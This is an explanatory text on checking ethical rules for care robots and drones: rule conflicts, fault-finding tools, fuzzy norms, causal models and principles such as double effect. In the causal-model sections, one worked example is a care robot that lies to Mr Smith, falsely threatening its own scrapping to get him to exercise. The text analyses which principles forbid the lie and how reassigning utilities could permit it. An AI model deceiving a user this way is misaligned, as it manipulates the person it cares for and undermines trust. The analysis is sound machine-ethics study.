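Suppose the bar lasts B minutes and the alarm sounds a minutes after the fall. The robot must call between a and a + 2 minutes. It cannot obey both rules if that whole period falls inside the bar, which happens when a ≤ B − 2. With a bar of 4 minutes, any alarm in the first 2 minutes makes obedience impossible. If the alarm sounds at exactly 2 minutes, the result depends on whether the bar includes its last instant, and the two checking methods described below differ on that.

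If B is less than 2, no value of a from 0 upwards satisfies the inequality, so the bar has to be shorter than 2 minutes. Calinescu and colleagues shortened it to 1 minute, which leaves the robot at least a minute to call, no matter how long after the fall the alarm sounds.

The shorter bar does not help in every case where the alarm comes before the fall, and no bar, however short, removes the problem entirely. Suppose the alarm sounds, the robot waits, and the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. The call is then due within 30 seconds, but the bar lasts a minute. A robot that always called at once would avoid this conflict, but the fire rule allows the delay and the robot cannot foresee the fall.

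The repair also creates a moral problem, because once the minute is over, nothing in the revised rule stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes, even when there is no fire. It would be more direct to keep the longer bar on calling and lift it if a smoke alarm sounds. This is awkward to write in the rule language, because the robot checks for exceptions when the fall happens and would miss an alarm that sounded a minute later. Calinescu and colleagues give a smoke alarm priority over the fall rule when they describe the robot's guardrails, but they omit that priority from their written rules. A robot that followed the description could rightly call 30 seconds after a fall and still fail verification against the written rules.

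### Four faults in a set of rules

A conflict is one of four faults that a checker can look for. Their definitions use runs, which are timed records of events and measures. Every set of rules permits some runs and excludes others.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The agent can reach a situation, without having broken any rule, from which no continuation obeys them all | The fall rule and the fire rule |
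| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not permit any new runs | A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, beside one that requires it within 20 |
| Insufficiency | Some permitted run contains behaviour that people want to prevent | The robot opens the curtains in front of an undressed user because no rule forbids it |
| Over-restriction | No permitted run contains some behaviour that the agent exists to provide | The fall rule stops the robot from calling help for an unconscious user |

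The original fall rule is too restrictive because it treats silence as refusal, and an unconscious person cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues fixed this by applying the prohibition only when the user is responsive. The robot therefore needed a new ability to ask whether the user is okay and detect whether they answer.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults formally. Let L(R) be the set of runs that a set of rules R permits. If C is the set of runs containing some unwanted behaviour, the rules are insufficient when L(R) and C share at least one run. If P is the set of runs containing some desired behaviour, the rules are over-restrictive when L(R) and P share none. A program can check for both faults by testing whether two sets share a run, but a shared run signals a fault for C and is the desired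 result for P.

Someone has to supply C and P. A checker can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, but it cannot identify a behaviour as harmful until a person describes it.

### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

Getir Yaman and colleagues use process algebra, a notation for describing systems by the sequences of events they can perform. Each rule becomes a small process that waits for its trigger and then monitors the response. An event called a tock marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker compares the rules in pairs to detect conflicts and redundancies.

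The method's great advantage is that the same notation can describe the robot, so in the fifth stage engineers can check a design against the rules already written. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the design made the robot slow to stop fetching ingredients when its user fell. The checker produced a run with five tocks between the fall and the call, one more than the rule allows.

Feng and colleagues use a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC to check all the rules together. It translates each rule into a logical formula. For example, the curtain rule becomes the statement that the curtains open within 30 minutes of every request made while the user is dressed. A program called a satisfiability checker then searches for a run that makes all the formulas true. If no such run exists, the program produces a proof, which LEGOS-SLEEC uses to highlight the clauses responsible.

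Some faults appear only when three statements are checked together. Suppose a robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, that it must open them within 30 minutes of such a request, is then redundant. Neither of the other rules implies it alone, so comparing rules in pairs would miss the redundancy. Over-restriction can arise in the same way. If a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot fulfil the purpose of staying with the user for half an hour.

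LEGOS-SLEEC can miss conflicts because it only looks for situations in which one rule directly blocks the response that another requires. It also does not check whether a robot follows the rules. Troquard and colleagues show that working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every possible set. This has not yet been a practical obstacle, since LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute on each set that Feng and colleagues gave it.

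They tried the tool on nine systems, including the home-care robot, a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and a monitor of drivers' attention. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system. The writers had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the tool found faults in all nine sets.

| Fault | Number found |
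|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |

These figures add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report only 40 for what appears to be the same exercise, so the total is uncertain. More than half the faults were gaps, which a search for conflicts and redundancies would not have revealed. Consistent with this, 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule and only 10 per cent removed one. The tool also reported six gaps because the writers had described the unwanted behaviour too broadly, and they dismissed these.

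Feng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. The people who wrote the rules and judged the reports were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from those who built the tool. The study shows that such faults survive careful review, but it provides weaker evidence of how well outsiders would manage with the tool.

The reports can be hard for non-engineers to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example from the process-algebra method, in which the whole explanation of a conflict is an event name, two readings of a measure and a row of tocks. The paper's tool uses a language model to describe the conflict in plain words and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology resolved all four faulty rules with this help, but only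 two of four by hand before the 25-minute limit. Both groups did the manual task second, when they may have been tired, so the result is only suggestive. Participants also found that some suggestions broke the rule language's syntax.

### Drafting errors and real dilemmas

When a checker finds that two rules clash, it cannot show whether the people who wrote them disagree. A simple way to find out is to describe the situation to them, without mentioning the rules, and ask what the agent should do. If they agree, the conflict is a drafting error, and the rules should be changed to match their answer.

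The conflict in Kleijwegt and colleagues' example looks like a drafting error. One rule requires a robot to call support within 2 minutes of any fall, and another forbids it from calling in the first 2 minutes if the emergency is minor. Whoever wrote the rules presumably didn't want an immediate call for a minor fall and forgot to add that exception to the first rule.

The conflict between the fall and the fire is also mostly a drafting error. Hardly anyone would leave a person on the floor of a burning house because they had declined help with a fall. The user refused a call about the fall and was never asked about a fire, so the proxy stood in for a decision the user had not made. This is a common-sense dilemma, in the terms used for the drone team, and the answer only has to be written down.

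Suppose there is no fire, but the user has probably broken a hip, is fully conscious, understands the danger and refuses a call for help. Calling overrides a competent person's decision about their own body, while waiting may leave them with a permanent injury. The team can write a rule that bars calls for one minute, four minutes or an hour. Each version is precise and free of conflict, but each trades some of the user's safety for autonomy, or the reverse, so rewording the rule changes which value is sacrificed without removing the dilemma.

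No checker would report this case as a conflict, because only one rule covers it and the robot can obey that rule. A rule set without conflicts may therefore contain dilemmas that its authors have settled, perhaps without noticing. It is worth recording who chose each exception and which value it favours, so that readers can tell a contested moral judgement from a corrected oversight.

A checker can also miss a dilemma because the rules leave out the physical facts. For the drone over the stadium, it finds a conflict between a rule against descending onto the crowd and a rule against climbing above 500 feet only if someone also states that the drone must do one or the other.

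Some apparent dilemmas disappear when the agent gains a capability. Once it could detect whether a user was responsive, it could distinguish unconscious people from those refusing help, and a voice link to a nurse might resolve some of the refusals. For the remaining dilemmas, Townsend and colleagues recommend that the team label the conflict irresolvable and adopt a policy for how to proceed. They do not expect consultation always to produce agreement and say more discussion may expose a deeper disagreement. Calinescu and colleagues list the problem as open. They call for ways to help people negotiate which values take priority, and for criteria for deciding when a set of rules is good enough.

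### Norms as matters of degree

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "undressed" and "highly distressed", and both are matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose handling them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. They also replace "unless" with a chain of if, then and else, which they consider clearer for a machine.

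Users set their own standard of dress by scoring types of clothing. In the example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a full dress 1, and a user whose clothes total at least 0.8 counts as dressed. A top with trousers therefore meets the standard, while a sock and a hat together do not.

Distress is harder to measure, so the robot estimates it from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It works out how well each reading fits a label such as "medium" or "high", and a table of rules links each combination of labels to low, medium or high distress (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Assadi and Inverardi put the number of possible rules at 243. That figure includes three rules for each of the 81 combinations, one per level of distress, but a working table would need only one rule per combination, or 81 in total.

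Each rule carries a weight w, equal to its worst-fitting reading, and the final score is the weighted average of the rules' distress values D:

score = (sum of w × D) ÷ (sum of w)

In the paper's example, the score of 0.635 is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

The method makes the meaning of a vague word explicit and lets it vary from person to person. It can also combine several signs of distress that would each be too weak alone. But it still leaves a sharp cutoff, because the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so a user who scores 0.59 gets the opposite treatment from one who scores 0.61.

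The threshold is also open to question. Assadi and Inverardi say that scores above 0.6 indicate mainly high distress, but their formula gives 0.635 when the medium rules carry 55 per cent of the weight and the high rules 45 per cent. The robot would then expose an undressed person whose readings fit medium distress better than high distress. Most people could spot a mistake in a rule written in words, but few lawyers or carers would check the arithmetic that contains this one.

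Assadi and Inverardi seem to overstate the method when they present it as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas. The original rule already put severe distress ahead of privacy. Fuzzy logic helps decide whether the distress is severe, but it never weighs distress against privacy, because anyone below the clothing threshold counts as equally undressed. Their version of the rule also drops the robot's explanation to the user.

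Fuzzy scores may be more useful inside an ordinary SLEEC rule. The language already accepts numerical measures, so a team could calculate distress with fuzzy logic and write the exception as "unless distress > 0.6". The existing checkers could still search the rules for faults, and anyone reading the rule could see the threshold and challenge it.

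## Describing a dilemma as a formal model

A formal model of a dilemma lists the agent's possible actions and their consequences, and gives the consequences a moral weight so that a program can apply an ethical principle to them. It includes physical facts that rules alone leave out, such as that the drone over the stadium must either come down or climb. The way an engineer writes the model can determine the verdict before the program applies any principle.

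### Building a causal agency model

The causal agency model comes from Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, a 2017 paper on a software library for robots that reason about ethics. The model has six parts, (A, C, F, I, u, W), which an engineer can fill in one at a time. The example below is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The sign ":=" means "is true exactly when".

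| Step | Part | In the trolley problem |
|---|---|---|
| List the actions | A | throw; refrain |
| List the consequences | C | one dies; five die |
| Link them by causal equations, one per consequence | F | one dies := throw; five die := not throw |
| State what the agent intends by each action | I | By throwing: to throw the switch, and that the five do not die |
| Assign whole-number utilities to actions and consequences | u | one dies −1; five die −5; one lives +1; five live +5 |
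| Set out the options | W | Throw and not refrain; refrain and not throw |

Every action and consequence is either true or false, and each option in W makes exactly one action true. The equations must not be circular, so if one consequence affects a second, the second cannot affect the first. A program can then work out the consequences in layers, starting with those that depend only on the actions. An agent's intentions must be consistent and include the action itself. They may also include consequences, but only those that the action influences.

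### Interventions and but-for causes

Some ethical principles depend on what an action causes, and the equations make it possible to test this. In an intervention, the engineer forces one variable to a chosen value, discards that variable's own equation if it has one, and recalculates everything that depends on it. A fact y is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both are true in the option the agent chose, and φ becomes false once an intervention makes y false. In symbols, where M is the model, w is the option and ⊨ means "makes true":

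M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

For the bystander who throws the switch, the calculation takes two rows.

| | throw | refrain | one dies | five die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bystander throws the switch | true | false | true | false |
| Intervention: "throw" becomes false | false | false | false | true |

Both consequences change, so throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one death and of the five people's survival. In the second row, neither action is true because the intervention changes "throw" but not "refrain".

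Without this recalculation, no action could cause anything but itself. Read literally, Lindner and colleagues' definition omits it and keeps every variable outside the intervention at its old value, but their own cases work only if the later variables change. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give a clearer definition, in which the intervention flips the chosen variable and, if that variable is a consequence, removes its equation.

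### The sinking boat and the lying robot

In Lindner and colleagues' second case, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea, the other three passengers will live; otherwise, all four will drown.

- ship sinks := not throw
- heaviest dies := throw or ship sinks
- three die := ship sinks

The utilities are −1 if the heaviest person dies and −3 if the other three die, with +1 and +3 if they live. When the crew throw the heaviest person overboard, they intend that the other three do not die. The second equation needs its "or" because the heaviest person dies in both options. If the engineer copied the equations from the trolley dilemma, the model would wrongly imply that this person survives when nobody throws them overboard.

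| | throw | ship sinks | heaviest dies | three die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew throw the heaviest person | true | false | true | false |
| Intervention: "throw" becomes false | false | true | true | true |

The heaviest person is dead in both rows, so the second half of the definition is not met. Throwing this person overboard is a but-for cause of the others' survival, but not of this person's death.

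Anyone watching would say that the crew killed somebody. The but-for test misses this because a second cause would have produced the same result. Lindner and colleagues mention that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has more elaborate definitions of cause, but they consider these irrelevant to their purposes. The boat example suggests that they are relevant, since under the but-for test, a principle that counts only the harms an action causes will leave out this death.

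The result also depends on how the engineer describes the death. Suppose the engineer splits it into "drowns after being thrown", which is true exactly when the crew throw, and "goes down with the ship", which is true exactly when the ship sinks. Throwing is now a but-for cause of the first. The events are the same, and neither the original description nor the split one is obviously the correct one.

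The third case is a care robot whose goal is to get the unmotivated Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him.

- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5, and the robot intends only that Mr Smith be healthy. If an intervention removes the false belief but leaves the lie in place, Mr Smith has no motivation, takes no exercise and is not healthy. His false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health. The robot is using something bad as a means to something good, which the principle of double effect forbids.

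### A reduced model for the drones

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* adapts this format to the drone team but keeps only (A, C, u, W), with no causal equations or intentions. Each action has exactly one consequence, and only consequences have utilities. A consequence is harmful if its utility is negative and harmless otherwise.

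The meaning of W also changes. Lindner and colleagues use it for the options open to the agent, which the engineer supplies. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn start with the same definition but then use W for the permissible actions, which the program works out by applying a principle.

In the lost-communication case, the drone has six possible actions. The utilities below are illustrative and are not Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's own.

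| Action | Consequence | Illustrative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Crash into an empty field | The drone is a wreck | −1 |
| Keep waiting for contact | The drone stays in the air, and nobody knows where | −3 |
| Hit infrastructure or vehicles on the ground | Damage to property | −4 |
| Hit animals | Injured animals | −5 |
| Hit something in the air | A damaged aircraft or drone | −6 |
| Hit people | Injured people | −10 |

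The first two rows follow Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's ranking, which assumes the wait has already gone beyond a reasonable time, so a crash that harms only the drone is the better option. The order of the middle rows is open to dispute, since something in the air might be a toy drone or a passenger aircraft.

This reduced form is easy to fill in, but it cannot distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. In the trolley problem, one action leads to one death and the other to five. The same is true when a person can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Most people judge the two cases differently, but the reduced form represents them identically.

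Abeywickrama and Ramchurn limit each action to one consequence. They call this a simplification and add that their model checker, MCMAS, currently supports no more than one. They consider this enough for their scenarios, but the emergency landing fits the limit poorly, because a drone that lands on a road with power lines may damage both the lines and itself. The engineer has to combine the two into a single consequence with a single number, so a reader of the model cannot tell how much of that number is for the drone.

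### How the model represents inaction

Lindner and colleagues represent refraining as a separate variable with no effects, partly because "not throwing the switch" would be ambiguous if the bystander had a third option. In their models, refraining therefore never directly causes harm, though it may let harm happen.

This result depends on which variable appears in the equation. Suppose the bystander refrains. Under "five die := not throw", an intervention that makes "refrain" false leaves "throw" false as well, so the five still die and refraining is not a but-for cause of their deaths. If the engineer writes "five die := refrain" instead, the same people die under each option, but refraining becomes a but-for cause of the five deaths.

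Under the new equation, however, throwing the switch no longer causes the five to survive. If an intervention makes "throw" false, "refrain" is still false, and the five live anyway. No single equation can make refraining the cause of the deaths and throwing the cause of the rescue, because the first requires the five to live when neither variable is true and the second requires them to die. An engineer therefore has to decide what happens when the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it, a case that cannot occur outside the model.

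The drone model avoids this puzzle by treating waiting as an action with its own consequence and utility. That seems the better choice for a machine, because someone programmed the drone to wait, and it is still flying over people while it does.

### Where the badness goes

An engineer who thinks that lying is bad can assign the −1 to Mr Smith's false belief or to the lie itself. The first choice fits the view that actions are wrong only because of their results, and the second fits a duty not to lie. The principle of double effect forbids the lie in both versions, but in a case that Dennis and Fisher describe, a similar choice decided whether a house would evacuate its occupants during a fire.

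A version of the model used with Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, adds a set B of background facts, such as a fire, which stay the same whatever the agent does. The example is set at night in a smart home that can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, or do both together.

- lights on := turn lights on
- people can see := lights on or daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt and people can see
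- people are safe := people leave or no danger in the house

The developers assigned a utility of +10 to people's safety and −1 to the lights being on, because the lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate people. But if an intervention turns the lights off, people can't see to leave, so they aren't safe. The lights are therefore a but-for cause of the rescue. Because their utility is negative, the program classified them as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation.

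The developers of Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The engineer would add "resources used := lights on" and move the −1 to this new consequence. Intervening to make "resources used" false leaves the lights on and the people safe, so resource use is a side effect and no longer a means.

The same repair would let the care robot lie. Suppose the engineer decides that a false belief is harmless in itself and is bad only because it damages Mr Smith's trust in the robot. The engineer then moves the −1 to "trust damaged := false belief", which plays no part in making him healthy, and the principle of double effect no longer forbids the lie. The change looks like a correction in the electricity case because nobody thinks a lit room is bad in itself, but many people think deceiving someone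 is. The repair is sound only if the engineer can justify it on grounds other than the verdict it produces.

Intentions must be specified with the same care. In Dennis and Fisher's simplified model, the house intends that people leave, but only their being safe has a positive utility. The principle of double effect requires the agent to intend something good. If consequences without a listed utility count as zero, the evacuation would still fail the principle after the repair, until somebody added safety to the list of intentions.

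Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that a model can be wrong even if the people it affects have approved its values. The smart-home model looked straightforward, but it let a cost of 1 block a benefit of 10. Few readers would expect this, and they argue that many people would have missed the fault.

### What the model leaves out

The verdict depends only on the consequences listed in the model. The lying model omits the chance that Mr Smith discovers the lie and stops believing the robot's warnings about his medicine. The lost-communication model omits the effect of losing the drone on the search. If the drone was the only one near a collapsed building, wrecking it in a field may leave a casualty undiscovered, and a utility of −1 would greatly understate that harm.

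The engineer also chooses whether to count survival as a good, and this choice is easy to miss. Lindner and colleagues assign a utility of +5 to the five people's survival and −5 to their deaths. If the engineer kept only the negative numbers, the bystander who throws the switch would intend nothing with a positive utility, and the principle of double effect would forbid throwing it. The ranking of the two options by total utility would stay the same.

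Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that their models do not represent the people affected. The model contains the fact that one person dies but does not connect that person with anyone who benefits, so a principle cannot depend on whether someone who is harmed is also compensated.

### Who sets the utilities

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn recognise that the people who set the utilities may be biased. They try to remove this risk by having the engineer only draw comparisons from a code of conduct or safety regulations. Their example is the Humanitarian UAV Code of Conduct, which covers the use of drones in disasters and conflicts.

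The 2016 text, which appears in Vota (2016), *You Are Following the Humanitarian UAV Network Code of Conduct, Right?*, has fourteen points. The first is that safety comes above all other concerns and that benefits must "clearly outweigh risks to persons or properties". The fourth is to do no harm, and the ninth is to avoid undue risk to the environment and wildlife. These points identify people, property and animals as things to protect, but they contain no ranking or numbers that would tell an engineer whether a falling drone should hit a cow or a parked ambulance.

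Abeywickrama and Ramchurn cite a 2021 version of the code, whose wording may differ. WeRobotics' *New! Fully Revised Code of Conduct on Using UAVs in Humanitarian Action* (2020) announced a complete revision, with the final version due in May 2021. Even a code with a full ranking would only move the judgement from the engineer to the people who wrote the code. According to WeRobotics' *Humanitarian Code of Conduct*, several dozen organisations and donors contributed to its revisions. Such broad input is a good safeguard against one person's prejudices, but not against assumptions that drone operators and their funders share.

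Engineers working on similar problems have chosen different rankings. In earlier work that Dennis and Fisher describe, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing under four principles. Harming people was the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft's safety therefore ranked above other people's property. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn instead prefer a crash that harms only the drone.

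The check on that ranking could not have revealed the difference. The team used a model checker to try every combination of four landing sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty road and an empty field. None of these landings counted as damaging the aircraft, so the ranking of the aircraft relative to property never affected the choice. A test of a ranking needs at least one case for each pair of values that could conflict.

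The claim about codes is partly right, because only the order of the utilities matters when each action has a single consequence and the principle picks the highest utility. The engineer then doesn't have to decide whether an injured person is twice or ten times as bad as an injured animal. In the full causal agency model, the sizes of the utilities also matter wherever a principle adds them together. In both cases, the engineer should record the source of each comparison and mark any that don't come from a code.

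### Separate utilities for different principles

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn write two tables of utilities for each dilemma. One is for the utilitarian principle, which permits the action with the best consequence, and the other is for the do-no-harm principle, which permits any action whose consequence has a utility of zero or more. Lindner and colleagues instead apply all their principles to the same utilities, so any difference between two verdicts must come from the principles. When each principle has its own table, the difference may come from the utilities, and a reader has to compare the tables line by line to tell.

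There is a reasonable argument for using two tables. The utilitarian principle uses only the order of the numbers, so adding 10 to every number in the lost-communication table would not change its result. Under the do-no-harm principle, the same addition would change every action from forbidden to permitted, including hitting people. An engineer who chose the numbers only to rank the actions may not have thought about where zero falls.

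That argument supports choosing the zero carefully, which an engineer can usually do in one table. For example, if wrecking the drone harms nobody, the field crash can have a utility of 0 in the table above and still rank first. One table is enough if the utilitarian order ranks every harmless action above every action that counts as harmful under do-no-harm. The engineer can then place zero between the two groups.

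Sometimes no single set of numbers fits both tables. Suppose the do-no-harm table gives waiting a 0, because a waiting drone hits nothing, and the field crash a −1, because it destroys equipment, while the utilitarian table ranks the field crash above waiting. The tables then rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, and the engineers should settle which outcome is worse, or at least write down the conflict, before they compare the principles.

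## Judging which actions are permitted

An ethical principle, applied to a model of a dilemma, determines which options are permitted and which are forbidden. Different principles can classify the same options differently. A principle may also forbid every option, in which case the agent still needs an instruction on what to do.

### Principles that look only at consequences

The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Let U(w) be the sum of the utilities of all the consequences in option w, counting survivals as well as deaths. The principle permits w when

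U(w) ≥ U(v) for every available option v

The utilities that Lindner and colleagues chose for their three cases give these totals.

| Case | Act | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Boat: throw the heaviest person overboard | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Care robot: lie to Mr Smith | −1 + 5 = 4 | −5 |

The principle therefore permits acting in all three cases and forbids refraining.

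The do-no-harm principle never compares options. In the drone model of *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, each action A has one consequence c(A), and the principle permits A when

u(c(A)) ≥ 0

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe this principle as avoiding actions with any negative consequences, which is ambiguous when an option has several. If every bad outcome counts, the principle forbids both options in all three cases, because someone dies, believes something false or stays in poor health whatever the agent does. If only harms that the action causes count, the principle permits refraining in each case and forbids throwing the switch and lying. It also permits throwing the heaviest person overboard, because the but-for test does not attribute that death to the crew.

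Rules against harm can also forbid ordinary actions that help people. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, points out that a fixed rule against harm would stop a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient.

The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, avoids adding utilities. Let G(w) be the set of good consequences in option w, and B(w) the set of bad ones. Option w dominates option v when

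G(v) ⊆ G(w) and B(w) ⊆ B(v), and at least one of these pairs of sets differs

w dominates v if it keeps everything good about v, adds nothing bad and improves on v in at least one respect. The principle permits any option that no other option dominates. In the trolley problem, each option saves someone who dies under the other, so neither dominates and the principle permits both. On the boat, throwing the heaviest person overboard dominates refraining, because that person dies either way and throwing them overboard saves the other three.

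The Pareto principle does not account for how much worse one outcome is than another. Lindner and colleagues also model a robot that can either kill three people or bake a cake. If the deaths score −3 and the cake −1, the principle permits both actions, because killing the people avoids the cake's negative score.

The Pareto principle permits every option that the utilitarian principle permits. An option that dominates another has more of the good consequences or fewer of the bad ones, so it has a higher total. No option can therefore dominate the one with the highest total.

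### Adding up lives

The score of 4 for throwing the switch depends on the assumption that five survivals can outweigh one death. Critics object that nobody experiences the total, and that other people's gains do not cancel the right of the person on the side track not to be killed. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. The total is again −1 + 5 = 4, so the utilitarian principle permits a killing that nearly everyone condemns.

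Adding up harms also allows many small ones to outweigh a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon argued that they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. A search drone could face a similar problem. Suppose finding a casualty adds 10,000 points and the noise of the flight subtracts one point for each resident. In a town of 20,000 people, the total would be negative, so the drone would not fly.

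If an engineer protects rights by giving each violation a negative utility, a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. With a utility of −10, throwing the switch would score −1 + 5 − 10 = −6, which is worse than −4 for refraining. But with ten people on the main track, throwing would score −1 and refraining −9, so the principle would permit the violation. Robert Nozick held that rights are constraints on what anyone may do, whatever the total utility. An engineer who agrees has to write a separate rule that excludes rights-violating options before adding utilities.

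The case for counting people is stronger when the harms are alike. If a rescuer can reach either one swimmer or two, but chooses as if the pair were one person, the rescuer gives the additional person's life no weight. Scanlon accepts an argument of this kind, so his objection to totals is compatible with saving the greater number. The German Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination also supports programming that reduces the number of injuries.

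Neither argument shows that an agent may save people by killing someone who was safe. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson came to reject even the standard view that a bystander may switch the trolley onto one person to save five. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she argued that a bystander who is not obliged to turn the trolley on himself may not turn it on someone else without that person's consent. For a drone, comparing total harm therefore seems most defensible when the harms are similar and the people affected are already at risk.

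### The five conditions of double effect

The principle of double effect takes account of how the agent brings about a good result. Lindner and colleagues permit an action only if it meets five conditions.

1. The action is good or neutral in itself: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c.
3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended c.
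4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: if u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0, then c is not a but-for cause of d.
5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of the action's direct consequences, meaning those it causes, add up to more than 0.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions. The one death is a side effect, because the five people would live even if that person survived, and the direct consequences add up to 4 if the lives saved are counted. Read strictly, though, the paper's definition of a direct consequence covers only listed facts that come true, such as "one dies". The sum would then be −1, and throwing the switch would be forbidden.

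Throwing the heaviest person overboard also passes. The sum in condition 5 is 3 because the but-for test excludes the death, and the action would still pass with the death included, since the sum would be 2. The action meets condition 4 because the death is not a means of saving the other three. The crew need the person's weight off the boat, and the others would live even if the person swam ashore.

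Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. If the crew can separate the death from the loss of weight, the surgeon can say that the patients need the visitor's organs but not the visitor's death. A model with the equations "one dies := operate" and "five live := operate" would let the surgeon meet all five conditions.

The lie to Mr Smith fails condition 4, or condition 1 if the engineer assigns the −1 to the lie itself.

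| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the person | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The utilitarian and Pareto principles give different verdicts on whether refraining is permitted in the trolley and lying cases. Acting gives a higher total in both cases but causes a harm that refraining would avoid, and under the Pareto principle the larger gain does not offset that harm. The two principles give the same verdict in the boat case because refraining saves nobody. Double effect differs from both in the lying case because only its verdict depends on whether the harm is a means.

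The table follows the paper in marking refraining as "not applicable" under double effect, on the grounds that refraining has no direct consequences in these models. But according to the paper's text, the principle permits refraining from using the switch and from lying. Read literally, the conditions forbid refraining, because condition 5 requires a sum greater than 0 and an action with no direct consequences has a sum of 0. The care robot would then have no permitted option.

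Condition 5 also compares an action's total only with zero, not with the totals of other available actions. Suppose the bystander has a second switch that sends the trolley down a track where it will kill three people. Pulling it scores −3 + 5 = 2 and passes, even though the first switch would save the same five people and kill only one. An engineer who uses this principle should also require that no other available action achieves the same good with less harm.

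### A richer logic of double effect

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use a logic for expressing what an agent believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. A program called a theorem prover checks whether the conditions of double effect follow from statements about the agent and its situation.

| Condition | Lindner and colleagues | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
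|---|---|---|
| The act itself | Its utility is at least 0 | A separate ranking of acts does not forbid it |
| Proportion | Direct consequences add up to more than 0 | Net utility up to a time H exceeds a positive threshold γ |
| Intention | The engineer lists what the agent intends | The prover derives what the agent intends |
| Means | Make the bad consequence false and recalculate | Remove every statement about the people or things in the bad effect, then see whether the good effect still follows |
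| Reluctance | Not included | The agent would rather not have to act |

The threshold lets a designer require more than a positive net utility. If it were 5, throwing the switch, which scores 4, would fail. The choice of H also matters because the logic adds up utilities moment by moment. Suppose Mr Smith's false belief has a utility of −1 a day from the first day, and good health has a utility of 5 a day from the tenth. The lie would have a net utility of −5 after ten days and 35 after twenty. The lie would still have to pass the test for means.

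That test works well for the trolley case. If the engineer deletes every statement about the person on the side track, the trolley still turns and the five still live, so the death is a side effect. In the boat case, the result depends on how the load is modeled. If the model calculates it from each passenger's weight, deleting the heaviest person leaves a lighter boat that floats, so the death is a side effect. If the model includes only the fact that the boat is overloaded, deleting that person means no one is thrown overboard but the boat is still overloaded. It sinks, so the death counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is "far from perfect".

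Their condition on bad intentions is also easy to pass by accident. It requires only that the prover cannot derive an intention to do harm, so an engineer who leaves out some of the agent's aims makes the agent look better. Their condition on reluctance is not yet formalised, because it involves reasoning about what the agent would prefer in a different situation.

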